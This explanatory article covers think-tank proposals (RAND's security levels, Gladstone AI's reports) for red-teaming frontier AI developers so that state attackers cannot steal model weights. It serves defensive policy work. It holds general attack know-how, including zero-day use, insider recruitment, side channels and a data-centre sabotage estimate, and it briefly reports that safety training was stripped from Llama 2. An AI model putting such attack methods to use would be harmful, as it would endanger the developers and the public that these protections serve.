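# Red-team testing in think-tank proposals for protecting AI model weights from state attackers

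## Weight theft, security levels and adversary emulation

In red-team testing, an organisation lets skilled people attack it as a real opponent would, to find out whether its defences hold. Since 2023 several policy groups, most of them American, have proposed it for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models among the most capable of their time. These groups expect foreign intelligence services to try to steal the files that hold a model's weights.

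### Model weights

Weights are the numbers that a model learns. A large language model converts text into numbers and puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions, in which the weights are the multipliers. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the output becomes useful, and the model's abilities depend on the resulting values.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND that gave later proposals much of their vocabulary, described weights as the end product of everything a developer spends on computing, data and better algorithms. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the finished weights avoids those costs and needs only computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together.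 RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Many employees know the architecture, and a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

A developer that sells access to its model over the internet can log what customers ask, refuse some requests and close accounts. It loses these controls over anyone who holds the weights and runs the model on their own machines. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests also gives little protection, because someone with the weights can remove that training. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk from February 2024, Jeffrey Ladish described how his group, Palisade Research, stripped the safety training from Meta's openly released Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

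*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND companion to the 2024 report, points out that stolen weights give "immediate, deployable capability", whereas a stolen training method is valuable only to a thief with the chips, data and engineers to use it. The method may still be worth more in the long run, since it helps the thief build every later model.

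The size of model weights favours the defender. The files run to terabytes, so copying them out takes time and leaves traces, and most people who use the model never need to touch them. An engineer can memorise an architecture, which makes it harder to protect. This is partly why RAND chose to focus on guarding weights. Theft is also permanent, and by RAND's count at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked by 2024.

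### Kinds of security test

Suppose Fenwick wants to know whether anyone could get at its weights. The cheapest way to find out is a penetration test, an authorised search for exploitable weaknesses in a defined system. Fenwick might hire two specialists for a fortnight to test the servers that answer customers' questions, then fix the flaws they report. The US government's catalogue of security controls, as quoted in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, defines such a test as one that measures resistance to attack within set constraints of time, resources and skill.

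How much the testers know beforehand makes a large difference. According to IEEE's *Penetration Testing*, testers in a black-box test start with only the target's name, while those in a white-box test also get documentation, source code and network diagrams. A grey-box test falls in between, and might give the testers an ordinary employee's login. White-box testing can simulate a state attacker more realistically, because a patient spy agency may well have stolen the diagrams already, and two specialists with a fortnight don't have time to do the same.

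A red-team exercise targets the whole organisation. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as a simulated attempt, under real-world conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. At Fenwick, the team would try to get the weights out by any route the contract allows. It might never touch the customer servers, and instead telephone the help desk posing as a researcher who has lost a password, or read a screen over someone's shoulder on a train. ATO Pathways lists telephone calls and shoulder surfing among the methods that belong in such an exercise. Fenwick would also learn whether its guards and analysts notice anything, which it could not learn from a list of software flaws.

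Adversary emulation begins with choosing an opponent to imitate. If Fenwick fears a criminal gang, its red team copies the tools and habits of gangs and gives up when a gang would move on to an easier victim. If Fenwick fears a state intelligence service instead, the team should have many months, purpose-built malware and perhaps a way in through the firm that maintains the cooling system. The result is evidence of how Fenwick would fare against that opponent, to the extent that the imitation is accurate.

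In common usage, these terms overlap. IADC Lexicon's *Red Team*, which adapts a US government definition, includes emulation in the term's meaning by defining a red team as a group that imitates a potential adversary's capabilities. The *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices from the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, treats penetration testing and red teaming as a single item and describes both as copying attackers' tactics, techniques and procedures. A policy paper that calls for "red-teaming" could therefore mean anything from Fenwick's two-week exercise to a year-long imitation of a foreign spy service. The budget, access and staffing that a proposal specifies are a better guide to the kind of test it means than the term it uses.

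Red-teaming can also mean searching for flaws in an AI system itself, for instance by trying to coax Fenwick's model into giving dangerous advice. NIST calls this *artificial intelligence red-teaming*. It is not at issue here, and a model could pass every such test even if its weights were stored on an unsecured server.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

Most of the proposals use a scale from RAND to specify which attackers a developer should be able to resist. The scale sorts attack operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and matches each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that should stop it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the attacker definitions unchanged in July 2026.

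| Class | Attack operation (OC) | Rough size of the operation | Matching security level (SL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | One person with some expertise; several days; up to $1,000 | Can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| 2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person with their own tools; several weeks; up to $10,000 | Can likely thwart most such efforts |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals; several months; up to $1 million. Or one insider with less money and skill but real access | Can likely thwart syndicates or insiders |
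| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions; a year; up to $10 million; state resources | Can likely thwart most such operations |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge; several years; up to $1 billion; state resources and access built up over decades | Could plausibly be claimed to thwart most such operations |

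The classes describe individual operations, so the same intelligence service can run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can each mount OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while only a handful of operations are OC5. The budgets cover a single operation and exclude the tools and networks that a state has already paid for, so they understate the resources behind an attack.

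RAND defines a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that "can likely" thwart its opponent. For SL5, the highest level, it requires only that someone could plausibly claim this, and in 2024 it judged that nobody could yet build an SL5 system. RAND also wrote a benchmark for each level, listing the measures it estimated to be the minimum, which include security testing from SL2 upwards. It offered the benchmarks as advice to security teams and said it did not intend to set a standard.

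### What sets the top class apart

Accounts of OC5 capabilities often include stocks of zero-days, physical access, tampering with suppliers, and recruited insiders. Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's nuclear enrichment plant at Natanz, combined all four. According to RAND, the operation used at least four zero-days. RAND also cites press reports that it involved attacks on five vendors and several front companies to get one mechanic into the plant with a USB device.

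A zero-day is a software or hardware flaw unknown to the vendor and the wider security community, so no fix exists. Criminals also have zero-days, which sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million each, depending on the platform. An earlier RAND study found that a typical one stays undetected by outsiders for five years. States can hold more of them at once than criminals can. RAND notes that Chinese law requires people who find such flaws to tell the government before they tell the vendor, and that the US government has a formal process for deciding which ones to keep for its own use. An attacker with two zero-days might get into Fenwick's network but then be detected by its monitoring software, while an attacker with fifty can also break that software and whatever Fenwick has placed behind it.

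RAND asked experts to score how likely a single operation of each class was to succeed with each of 38 types of attack. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent and a score of 5 means more than 80 per cent. The imagined victim was an average technology company with SL1 protection, and the experts agreed much less about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower classes, so the scores are rough. A selection shows where the classes part company:

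| Type of attack | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and using individual zero-days | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Direct access to zero-days at scale | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Tampering with services and equipment the company uses | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing or persuading an employee | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting a trained agent hired | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Evading physical access controls | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 2 | 2 | 4 |
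| Armed break-in | 1 | 2 | 4 |

By these scores, a capable criminal group could carry out bribery and ordinary supply-chain attacks, and large stocks of zero-days already distinguish OC4 from the classes below it. The widest gaps between OC4 and OC5 are in only six of the 38 attack types, whose scores rise by two points. Apart from attacks on isolated networks, these all involve buildings, people or pressure on the company itself, such as an investor using a stake in the company to obtain access.

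Human attacks also need less persuasion than outsiders tend to think. A recruiter can hide that they work for a foreign state. If a Fenwick engineer believes that AI research should be more open, or slower, the recruiter can pose as a campaigner for that cause. An intelligence service can also place its own candidates, including people it trained long before it had heard of Fenwick. A state can even buy a supplier. For decades the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened the devices it sold to other governments.

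All this makes OC5 hard to imitate. A hired team can buy a zero-day and lie to a help desk, but it cannot easily spend five years getting an agent onto Fenwick's research staff, and no contract will allow it to threaten an engineer's family.

### The proposals, 2023 to 2026

- 2023: RAND publishes an interim report, which Ladish describes as a ten-page teaser for the full study. Sella Nevo, one of its authors, tells VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that models could plausibly matter to national security within two years.
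- Early 2024: Gladstone AI, a small American company that advises on AI risk, publishes an action plan for the US government.
- May 2024: RAND publishes its final report, with the OC and SL scales in full. RAND's *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024), a newsletter of 30 May, announces it.
- 2025: Gladstone publishes a second report, on what it would take to secure a national project to build superintelligent AI.
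- 2025: The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes regular attacks on developers by US agencies.
- Over the same period: The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that works mainly on defence, takes up the subject in several papers.
- 2026: The SL5 Task Force, a group formed to work out what RAND's top level would require in practice, issues a draft standard.

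The US State Department commissioned Gladstone's 2024 action plan. No government commissioned the other documents; gifts from supporters paid for RAND's final report, for example. Josh Wallin, one of the two peer reviewers RAND thanks, was at CNAS, so agreement among the groups is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

None of the documents is binding on developers. They can be compared on who carries out the tests, how often the tests take place, and what a developer may claim about its ability to keep out state attackers if the testers fail to reach the weights.

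## What RAND's benchmark requires at each level

Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, says in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview (*Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*) that one reason to use red teams is that nobody can prove from first principles that a company's defences are sound. One badly written line of code can undo the security of a whole system, and a list of precautions won't reveal it. Nevo would rather let a talented team try to reach the weights and see whether it succeeds.

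The report recommends 167 security measures, by Nevo's count. About a dozen involve someone attacking the developer or searching its systems for flaws. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it, so a developer at SL4 also runs the tests listed for SL1 to SL3.

| Level | Test | Who carries it out | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Review for flaws | The developer's security team | At least once a year |
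| SL2 | Review and penetration test | An accredited outside organisation | Before the system counts as secure |
| SL2 | Bug bounty | Outsiders who report flaws | No interval given |
| SL2 | Fake phishing and similar drills on staff | The security team | No interval given |
| SL3 | Penetration testing, especially of the software that gives access to the weights | The security team | Continuously |
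| SL3 | Penetration testing of buildings and entrances | No tester named | No interval given |
| SL3 | Advanced red-teaming | An elite outside team | No interval given |
| SL4 | Research and red-teaming on ways to attack the interfaces to the weights | No tester named | Continuously |
| SL4 | Physical red-teaming of the place where the weights are kept | No tester named | No interval given |
| SL4 | Automated attempts to send data out | Software placed beside the weights | Continually |
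| SL4 | Manual attempts to get data out | A team, not further described | No interval given |
| SL5 | Search for zero-days and other crucial flaws | A dedicated team | Standing |

SL4 also adds a condition on the outside red team, which must have a record of dealing with foreign intelligence services.

### From a yearly review to an outside test

At SL1, Fenwick's own security team looks for flaws at least once a year. RAND accepts that this team may be a single person, who would be checking their own work. SL1 is meant to stop amateurs, and RAND says it won't reliably stop anyone more skilled.

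SL2 is the first level that involves outsiders. An accredited organisation has to review the system and carry out a penetration test before anyone treats it as secure. The benchmark doesn't specify who should grant the accreditation, how long the test should last or what the testers should know beforehand, so a short black-box test would satisfy the wording.

Fenwick also runs a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. The bounty brings in many more people than Fenwick could hire, but they can examine only what they can reach from outside. The security team sends colleagues fake phishing emails and tries other common tricks on them to find out who needs more training.

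The SL2 tests leave a large gap because RAND excludes insiders from the threats that SL2 should stop, even though it calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. If Fenwick has passed its SL2 test, it still knows little about what a bribed engineer, or a hacker using that engineer's laptop, could do.

### The outside team at SL3

RAND asks for a much bigger security team at SL3, with at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of the company's headcount, whichever is larger. At least one member must have hands-on experience with the hacking groups of capable states. The team runs penetration tests continuously, and the company must also have someone test its doors, guards and locks.

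The main addition is an outside red team, which RAND specifies in much more detail than the SL2 testers. The team should be skilled enough to simulate an attacker of the relevant class, know how state hacking groups work, understand operating system internals, and have a record of finding and exploiting flaws. RAND expects that such teams will often include people from places like Google's Project Zero, which looks for zero-days in widely used software, or Microsoft's Security Response Center.

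Red teams also need enough money for complicated attacks. RAND gives no figure, but its definition of an OC3 operation, with ten professionals and up to $1 million, is a guide. If Fenwick pays two consultants for a fortnight, it has not simulated an operation of that size.

Fenwick gives the team its system design and source code, which makes this a white-box test. At SL3, RAND tells defenders to assume that attackers have unexpected advantages, such as having studied the system longer than its developers have. A contracted red team can't spend that long. According to 80,000 Hours, Nevo sees the documents as a head start that replaces months of reverse engineering.

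Employee credentials serve a similar purpose. SL3 is the first level that should stop insiders, so the team needs to find out what an ordinary employee could steal. With the same login, the team can also test what an outsider could do after taking over an employee's account. Fenwick can therefore assume that someone could trick a researcher into giving up a password, and learn what would happen next.

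Beyond this, the team can have any access or information it asks for, provided the request lets it test another part of the system. If the red team spends three months failing to get past Fenwick's login page, for example, it can ask for a way past and test the defences behind the page, which the exercise would otherwise never reach.

Lastly, the team must pay special attention to the interface to the weights and to the system that checks who is using it. At SL3 no one, including authorised staff, should be able to read the weight files directly. Researchers work through restricted software instead, and small mistakes in that software can be serious. RAND gives the example of a function that returns one weight at a time, which looks harmless but lets a thief copy the whole model by running it repeatedly.

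RAND's example figures conflict in a way that a good red team should catch. One way to restrict researchers is to let them run any code on a secure server but limit how much data comes out. RAND suggests a total annual limit of, for instance, less than 1 per cent of the size of the weights. It also suggests that each researcher could have a quota of one gigabyte a month, across perhaps 50 accounts. If all 50 used their full quotas, they could take out 600 gigabytes a year, which is 60 per cent of a one-terabyte model.

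The theft would take less time if the thief didn't need full precision, and RAND advises developers to assume that 4 bits of each weight are enough. If Fenwick stores its terabyte model at 16 bits per weight, the thief needs only 250 gigabytes, which someone controlling all 50 accounts could take in five months. RAND does recommend a wide safety margin, and few attackers would control every account. Still, a red team with the design documents could make this calculation on its first day, while a team without them might never learn that the quotas exist.

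### How Nevo would run the exercise

Nevo also suggested in an interview with 80,000 Hours that a developer could give its red team three cards, each standing for a zero-day. When the team meets a system it can't break, it plays a card and the exercise continues as if it had broken in. The cards cost almost nothing, whereas real zero-days can cost millions of dollars.

The cards only work if the developer accepts the result. If the team reaches Fenwick's weights after using two cards and a borrowed login, Fenwick's managers might object that a real attacker would have had neither. Nevo answers that the team received these advantages because a more capable attacker would have them, so the win counts.

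Nevo also wants the security team not to be told what the testers are doing, since defenders who expect an attack will probably notice it. The testers' pay should depend partly on success, which should include staying hidden. Nevo has heard organisations say that their red teams always get in but that the defenders always detect them. If testers earn their reputation by getting in and lose nothing when they are detected, they have little reason to be careful, so the detection rate is weak evidence that the defenders would catch a patient spy.

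The benchmark's testing measures include none of these rules, so a developer could meet every written condition and still run a weak exercise, for example by telling its analysts which week the red team will arrive.

### Starting from the weights at SL4

At SL4 the weights sit in what RAND calls a protected setup, which may be one server or a whole data centre. It has only a few defined connections to the outside, so testers can test them thoroughly, often by hand. RAND acknowledges that this reduces the developer's convenience and productivity considerably more than the lower levels do.

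People now work continuously on new ways to attack the interfaces to the weights, and a red team also tries to get into the protected setup physically. By this stage, guards and electronic systems should stop one person, or two acting together, from getting in without further approval, and nobody should be able to bring a phone or laptop near the machines. The red team might forge a maintenance order for the cooling system or hide a storage device in a toolbox.

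Two other tests start inside the protected setup. In the automated one, Fenwick installs software there that tries to copy itself and contact a machine on the internet. Some practitioners call this blue-dye testing, after the dye plumbers use to find leaks. If an engineer opens a connection for a repair and forgets to close it, the software may get a message out that night. An outside team that visits once a year would probably miss the open connection.

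Software tests only the routes that someone has programmed into it, so SL4 also includes manual testing. A team starts at the server that holds the weights and looks for a way out, then Fenwick closes the routes the team finds. Because the testers don't need to break in first, they can show that a thief inside could get the data out even when no one has found a way in.

The outside red team from SL3 must also meet a higher standard, a "proven track record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services". This phrase is open to interpretation, because a company that has removed Chinese or Russian hackers from its clients' networks has dealt with foreign intelligence services but may never have planned an operation like theirs. Most people who have planned such operations learned how while working for a government.

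RAND is clearer about Fenwick's own staff. The security team should have about 100 people, including at least ten with hands-on experience of state-level hacking, and the team's experience should cover attack and defence. It should include a significant number of experts who can find zero-days in widely used products. An SL4 developer therefore employs people who could serve on a strong red team, although they can't give outsiders an independent view of their employer.

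### The one addition at SL5

Under red-teaming and penetration testing, SL5 adds only a dedicated team of top specialists who look for new zero-days and other flaws that might affect the system. RAND compares the team to Project Zero, with more emphasis on protecting weights. Fenwick already had people with this skill at SL4, but at SL5 some of them, or others like them, work only on this.

All other testing carries over from the lower levels. An OC5 operation has ten times as many people as an OC4 operation and up to a hundred times the budget, but the benchmark does not require a matching increase in the red team's budget, staff or experience.

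One could read the SL3 conditions as becoming more demanding at higher levels. The outside team must be able to simulate an attacker "with the relevant capabilities", and at SL5 that attacker is a top-priority state operation. On this reading, the benchmark demands a much stronger team at SL5, but probably one that no company could hire. Nevo concedes in the interview with 80,000 Hours that matching such an attacker's resources becomes implausible at the highest levels, and offers the cards, credentials and documents as a cheaper substitute.

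Part of the explanation may be that RAND relies more on how the system is built at SL5. Outside production use, the weights sit on a network with no outside connections, and at most 50 gigabytes of data may leave it each month by any means. Engineers also formally verify the most important hardware by proving mathematically that it meets its specification. Such a proof covers cases that no tester would think to try, but it does not protect against a guard who takes a bribe.

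In 2024 there was no finished SL5 system to attack. RAND said that implementing all of the level's measures would probably require help from the national security community. One measure for production use was a tamper-resistant device that would hold the weights, run the model and be physically unable to release the weights, and RAND knew of no existing version.

### One failed layer fails the system

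The benchmark's strictest testing rule appears under organisational policies, separately from the red-teaming measures. From SL3 upwards, a developer must maintain independent security layers, which RAND defines as layers that are each believed to stay secure even if all the others fail completely. SL3 requires two, SL4 four and SL5 eight. Reviewers and red teams test each layer separately, and if they break one, the whole system counts as having failed.

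The number of layers required at each level depends on what the attackers can do. Two layers should protect against an attacker who occasionally has a zero-day or a new idea. At SL4 the attackers probably have many zero-days, and at SL5 they can keep producing them quickly.

Suppose Fenwick is aiming for SL4 and wants to show that nobody could steal its weights over a network. It puts forward four layers, all built from measures in RAND's benchmark:

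- Code approval: nobody can change the code that handles the weights until other staff have approved the change and 24 hours have passed.
- Interface chip: outside requests reach the weights only through a specialised chip, which accepts requests to use the model and cannot run other programs.
- Sealed processor: the weights stay encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor, which runs only code that carries Fenwick's digital signature.
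- Output limit: the cables leaving the protected setup can carry no more than 5 per cent of the size of the weights in a year.

The red team first tests code approval by assuming that the chip, the sealed processor and the output limit have all failed. An intruder could then connect to the server and copy the weights without changing any code. Code approval is useful, but it can't stop the theft alone. It therefore isn't an independent layer, which leaves Fenwick with three at most.

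The interface chip does better, because the testers can't make it pass on anything except the model's answers, even when they assume that the weights sit unencrypted behind it on a server with an unlimited connection.

To test the sealed processor, the red team assumes that the other three defences have failed and that it therefore controls code approval. It writes a program that prints out the decrypted weights, and Fenwick's approval system signs it. Because the signature is valid, the processor runs the program. Fenwick had believed that the processor and code approval were separate defences, but the processor depended on code approval. RAND's design for SL5 addresses this weakness by building the restrictions into the hardware, so that a signature alone is not enough.

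To test the output limit, the team takes full control of a server holding unencrypted weights. The main cables are as slow as Fenwick promised, but an engineer finds a second line with no limit, installed so that a supplier can monitor the power equipment.

Fenwick has failed, even though the chip withstood the attack and a real attacker might never have got past it. A conventional exercise, in which the team starts outside and tries to reach the weights, could have stopped at the chip and produced a reassuring report.

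Some simple arithmetic shows how demanding the rule is. Assume that a good red team has a one in ten chance of breaking any given layer and that the chances are unrelated. (The one in ten is invented for illustration.)

| Layers | Chance that an attacker breaks all of them | Chance that testers break at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (SL3) | 1 in 100 | 19% |
| 4 (SL4) | 1 in 10,000 | 34% |
| 8 (SL5) | 1 in 100 million | 57% |

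Adding layers makes theft less likely but the test harder to pass. With eight layers, Fenwick would fail more often than not, even though almost no one could steal from its system. The rule makes sense because the tiny figures in the middle column depend on the layers being independent, and Fenwick's were not. If all eight layers run on the same operating system, a single zero-day might break them all.

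When testers simulate the failure of other layers, they need to receive everything an attacker would gain by breaking those layers, including keys and accounts. If they only switch code approval off, they will not discover that its signing key also opens the sealed processor.

RAND doesn't say whether each layer has to stop every sort of theft. Fenwick's chip wouldn't stop a guard from walking out with a disk, and armed guards are no defense against a stolen password. RAND also doesn't address developers who build more layers than required. If Fenwick built five layers and testers broke one, the system would fail under the rule as written, even though it would still have the four layers SL4 requires. A developer might respond by declaring only the four layers it trusts most.

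### No government tester and no fixed interval

The benchmark does not name a government agency as a tester at any level, and it sets no interval for tests by outsiders. Its only numerical deadline for testing is at SL1, where Fenwick's own staff must look for flaws at least once a year.

RAND suggests precise schedules for some other security measures. At SL3, it suggests that personal devices should install critical security updates within two days, that guards should look for intruders every hour or so, and that staff with access to the weights should go through extensive screening every six months. At SL5, it suggests weekly inspections for drill holes, replaced cables and hidden devices. It suggests no comparable schedule for the elite red team. Fenwick could hire an excellent team in 2027, pass the test, rebuild half its data centre and not invite anyone back until 2030, without clearly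 breaking any of the conditions.

The continuous tests reduce this risk, since the security team or the blue-dye software might detect a problem in the new data centre. But Fenwick's own staff, or software that they maintain, would do most of the checking. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Nevo argues that this is inadequate when a government or the public wants reassurance, because a company has too strong an incentive to declare itself secure.

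Both omissions are probably due to the report's scope, which covered measures that AI companies could carry out themselves and left government action aside. A company can hire an elite team, but it can't order an intelligence agency to attack it. RAND's benchmarks were also advisory, so there was no regulator to set a timetable or receive the results.

RAND expected companies to need government help in building the defences, but did not say the same about testing them. At SL4, counterintelligence agencies might help to monitor the people with direct access to the weights. At SL5, the national security community might provide a list of trusted hardware suppliers, and developers should ask the relevant agencies for advice on tamper-proof enclosures. An SL5 system should have protection equivalent to that required for some of the most sensitive US secrets, though RAND says it does not need government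 accreditation.

### RAND's interim and later reports

The details above come from the final report of May 2024. The 2023 interim report was only ten pages, too short to cover anything close to 167 measures. VentureBeat reported that the interim report identified about 40 ways to attack. The final report lists 38, so the number barely changed. The 2024 text is the one to use for the conditions on red teams and the layer rule.

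A government tester appears in Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*. This later RAND study looked at seven American systems for enforcing security rules, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and used them to sketch four approaches for AI. The approaches differ in who checks the developers:

| Approach | Who is in charge | Checks on security | Security achieved, by RAND's estimate |
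|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | A new institute in the US Department of Commerce, created by Congress | Independent government penetration testing, audits and inspections | High |
| Authorisation to sell to the federal government | An extension of the existing programme for approving cloud services | Regular vulnerability scans and periodic outside audits | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium of companies and other interested groups | Regular vulnerability scans and periodic outside audits | Medium-low |
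| Self-regulation with government help | The developers | Wider access to government penetration testing | Low |

Mandatory standards are the only approach under which the government would test developers without needing their consent. Mitch and colleagues also see the greatest potential for defending against states in this approach, and its standards would include protection from state attackers as a goal. A developer that failed to comply could face penalties, public disclosure or an order to suspend operations. The rules would apply to every developer of high-risk models, though, and the study warns that overly strict requirements could slow innovation and keep out small firms.

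Under the self-regulation approach, the government would offer testing as a service, which Fenwick could request and a competitor with weaker defences could decline. The two intermediate approaches rely on vulnerability scans and audits, which are much less like an attack. A scan looks for known flaws, so it can't find a zero-day, and an auditor checks whether Fenwick has the required controls but doesn't necessarily try to defeat them.

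Mitch and colleagues say the choice of approach should depend on how dangerous AI is likely to become and whether the market gives companies enough reason to protect themselves. A government-led system may be justified if policymakers think frontier AI could eventually cause catastrophic harm. RAND has therefore moved from naming no government tester to including one among several options.

The comparison of the approaches gives no frequency for the government penetration tests. Risk reports under the mandatory system are quarterly, and audits under the two middle approaches are "periodic". A penetration test is also a modest requirement, and the comparison doesn't specify the 2024 benchmark's elite team, employee logins or layer-by-layer testing.

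The 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adds to what Fenwick would test. It sets five separate security levels for algorithmic insights, meaning the methods and know-how behind a model. A developer first meets an appropriate level for its weights and then adds the new measures, so the earlier tests still apply.

Because insights are spread across documents, conversations and people's memories, the study relies on compartments to protect them. Fenwick might divide its research into six areas and give each employee access only to the areas they need. At the fourth level, encryption separates the compartments, and even a spy employed at Fenwick should be able to reach only one. Each compartment needs its own independent security assessment and red-team exercise, which should cover both how Fenwick set up the barriers and how its systems enforce them.

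Compartments divide up the secrets, whereas the layers in the 2024 report all protect the same files. If testers break into one compartment, they have exposed one area of research, and Fenwick still needs to know whether they can move from there into another. Six compartments would require six assessments and six exercises, which is considerable work for a company whose researchers regularly start new projects and change teams.

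A developer can avoid this work by choosing a lower level for its insights than for its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company at the fourth level for weights and the second for insights. At the second level, compartments are only an informal practice of sharing research with those who need it. For companies that choose the fourth level for insights, the researchers describe compartment exercises but don't name a government tester or specify an interval between exercises.

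## What Gladstone AI asked for in 2024 and 2025

Three months before RAND published its advisory benchmarks, Gladstone AI urged the US government to make security measures compulsory. The State Department had commissioned the work in November 2022 as part of a $250,000 contract, according to TIME. Gladstone was a four-person company that ran technical briefings on AI for government employees.

Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) based *Defense in Depth* on thirteen months of work and conversations with more than 200 people in governments, cloud companies, AI developers and elsewhere. They state on the first page that the views are their own, not the government's.

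### The 2024 route to compulsory security

Gladstone AI thought ordinary policymaking might be too slow to keep up with AI, so its plan starts with what the executive branch could do without waiting for Congress.

In the first one to three years, the government would impose interim safeguards on developers. An interagency task force would coordinate and oversee them, and a new AI Observatory would keep officials informed about what developers were building. From about the fourth year, a law would make the system permanent. It would create a regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, that could write rules and license the development and deployment of AI. Developers could also face civil and criminal liability.

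The first step was legally uncertain. *On the Gladstone Report* (Mowshowitz, 2024) reviews the full 284-page plan, which Gladstone supplied on request. According to Mowshowitz, the plan lists four laws, including the Defense Production Act, that might let the executive act alone, but acknowledges that they might not apply. The fallback was to ask developers to comply voluntarily, which Mowshowitz expected to achieve little.

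The licensing system would sort models into four tiers, mainly by the computing power used to train them. Gladstone AI regarded a leak of weights from the third tier as "an irreversible event that could create significant national security risk". Mowshowitz objected that the thresholds were far too low, since they would have put GPT-4 in the fourth tier, for models Gladstone considered too dangerous to develop. Edouard Harris, the lead author, replied that the numbers were only examples. The plan gave the regulator broad freedom to set the rules because any fixed threshold would soon be out of date.

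The full plan includes cybersecurity requirements, according to Mowshowitz, and would give developers a legal duty of care that covers protecting their weights. Gladstone AI answers the complaint that regulation would hold American companies back by arguing that theft does too, because it hands their lead to foreign rivals.

The published executive summary mentions neither red-teaming nor penetration testing. In it, Harris and colleagues ask for security standards that the government would develop and regularly review, but they don't describe how anyone would check that a developer met them. The summary therefore doesn't show whether Gladstone wanted compulsory red-teaming of developers in 2024. It does offer a legal route to it, since a regulator that can withhold Fenwick's licence could also require Fenwick to admit an elite outside team of the kind RAND describes, and could decide how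 often the team comes back.

### A walk through a data centre

Gladstone's second report, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), covers testing directly. Harris and Harris spent 12 months studying how the US government could build and protect superintelligence, by which they mean AI significantly more capable than humans at all tasks. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including veterans of the most selective special forces units, people who had run state hacking campaigns, and researchers and executives at AI developers.

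In November 2024 Gladstone AI joined a group of former special forces operators and intelligence professionals on a visit to a data centre that housed AI machines for one of the giant cloud computing companies. The visitors asked who had made the fire alarms, who had constructed the building, and where the minerals in the AI chips had been processed. An attacker could exploit any of these long before the first server arrived.

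The group found the defences uneven. For example, visitors would have had trouble photographing the server rooms but could easily have done something else, which is blacked out in the report. One operator estimated that a strike on a key component would cost less than $20,000 if the attacker already had the necessary parts. When asked how long repairs would take, the site's security lead said, "A year? Six months at least."

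Harris and Harris conclude from this exchange that an attacker with $20,000 to $30,000 could shut down a $2 billion facility for more than six months. They estimate that a fix would cost a few hundred thousand dollars.

An expert looked at the data centre and described an attack, and the security lead estimated the damage, but nobody carried the attack out. This is a quick way to find a weakness, and when the weakness is this cheap to fix, the site has little reason to wait for proof. But the visit didn't establish whether a team could get the parts into position, whether the guards would notice, or whether the component would break as the operator expected. It also covered only one site, and Gladstone AI reports that security varies widely between data centres.

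That attack was sabotage, whereas RAND's benchmarks concern theft. Harris and Harris consider this a gap in RAND's work and argue that the two threats are connected. Suppose Fenwick is racing a Chinese developer when someone wrecks its best-protected data centre. Fenwick can stop work and fall behind, or it can move to a less secure building, where a spy can steal the weights.

The argument depends on Fenwick being in a race. If Fenwick can wait, it can keep a copy of the weights locked away while it rebuilds. The authors accept this exception and credit it to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks.

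### Accounts from inside the developers

The most serious claim about weights comes from a former OpenAI researcher, who told the authors about two flaws. The authors redact what the first flaw let users do, but give access to the weights of the company's most valuable model as an example. The researcher believed the second would have let any employee copy weights off the company's servers undetected. Someone who exploited both could have accessed the weights and taken them. The researcher said that security staff and managers knew about both flaws but left them unfixed for months. The researcher didn't know whether anyone had fixed them since.

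Red-teamers had found the second flaw, and OpenAI's internal documents and chat channels recorded it, so this part of the story seems to come from an authorised test with a written result. But readers have only one unnamed person's memory of the test, and can't tell who the testers were, what access they started with, or whether they copied any weights. "Undetected" is the researcher's assessment and may not have been a finding of the test.

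If the account is accurate, the test revealed flaws that the company failed to fix. A red team can show Fenwick how an employee could steal its model, but the model is no safer until someone fixes the weakness. Harris and Harris assume that China probably knew about the flaws too, since two outside researchers had heard about them.

Gladstone AI's team saw one attack succeed in a live demonstration, in which someone reconstructed the architecture of a small AI model using only measurements of its hardware's power use. This is a side-channel attack, which exploits the electricity, radio waves, sound or vibration that a machine gives off as it works. The demonstration is better evidence than an interview, but it involved a small model and revealed its architecture, not its weights.

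Others have argued that side channels carry too little data for attackers to steal weights directly, although they might reveal the decryption keys. Harris and Harris think it plausible that some states can extract the weights themselves this way under certain conditions. Most of the passage leading up to this judgement is blacked out.

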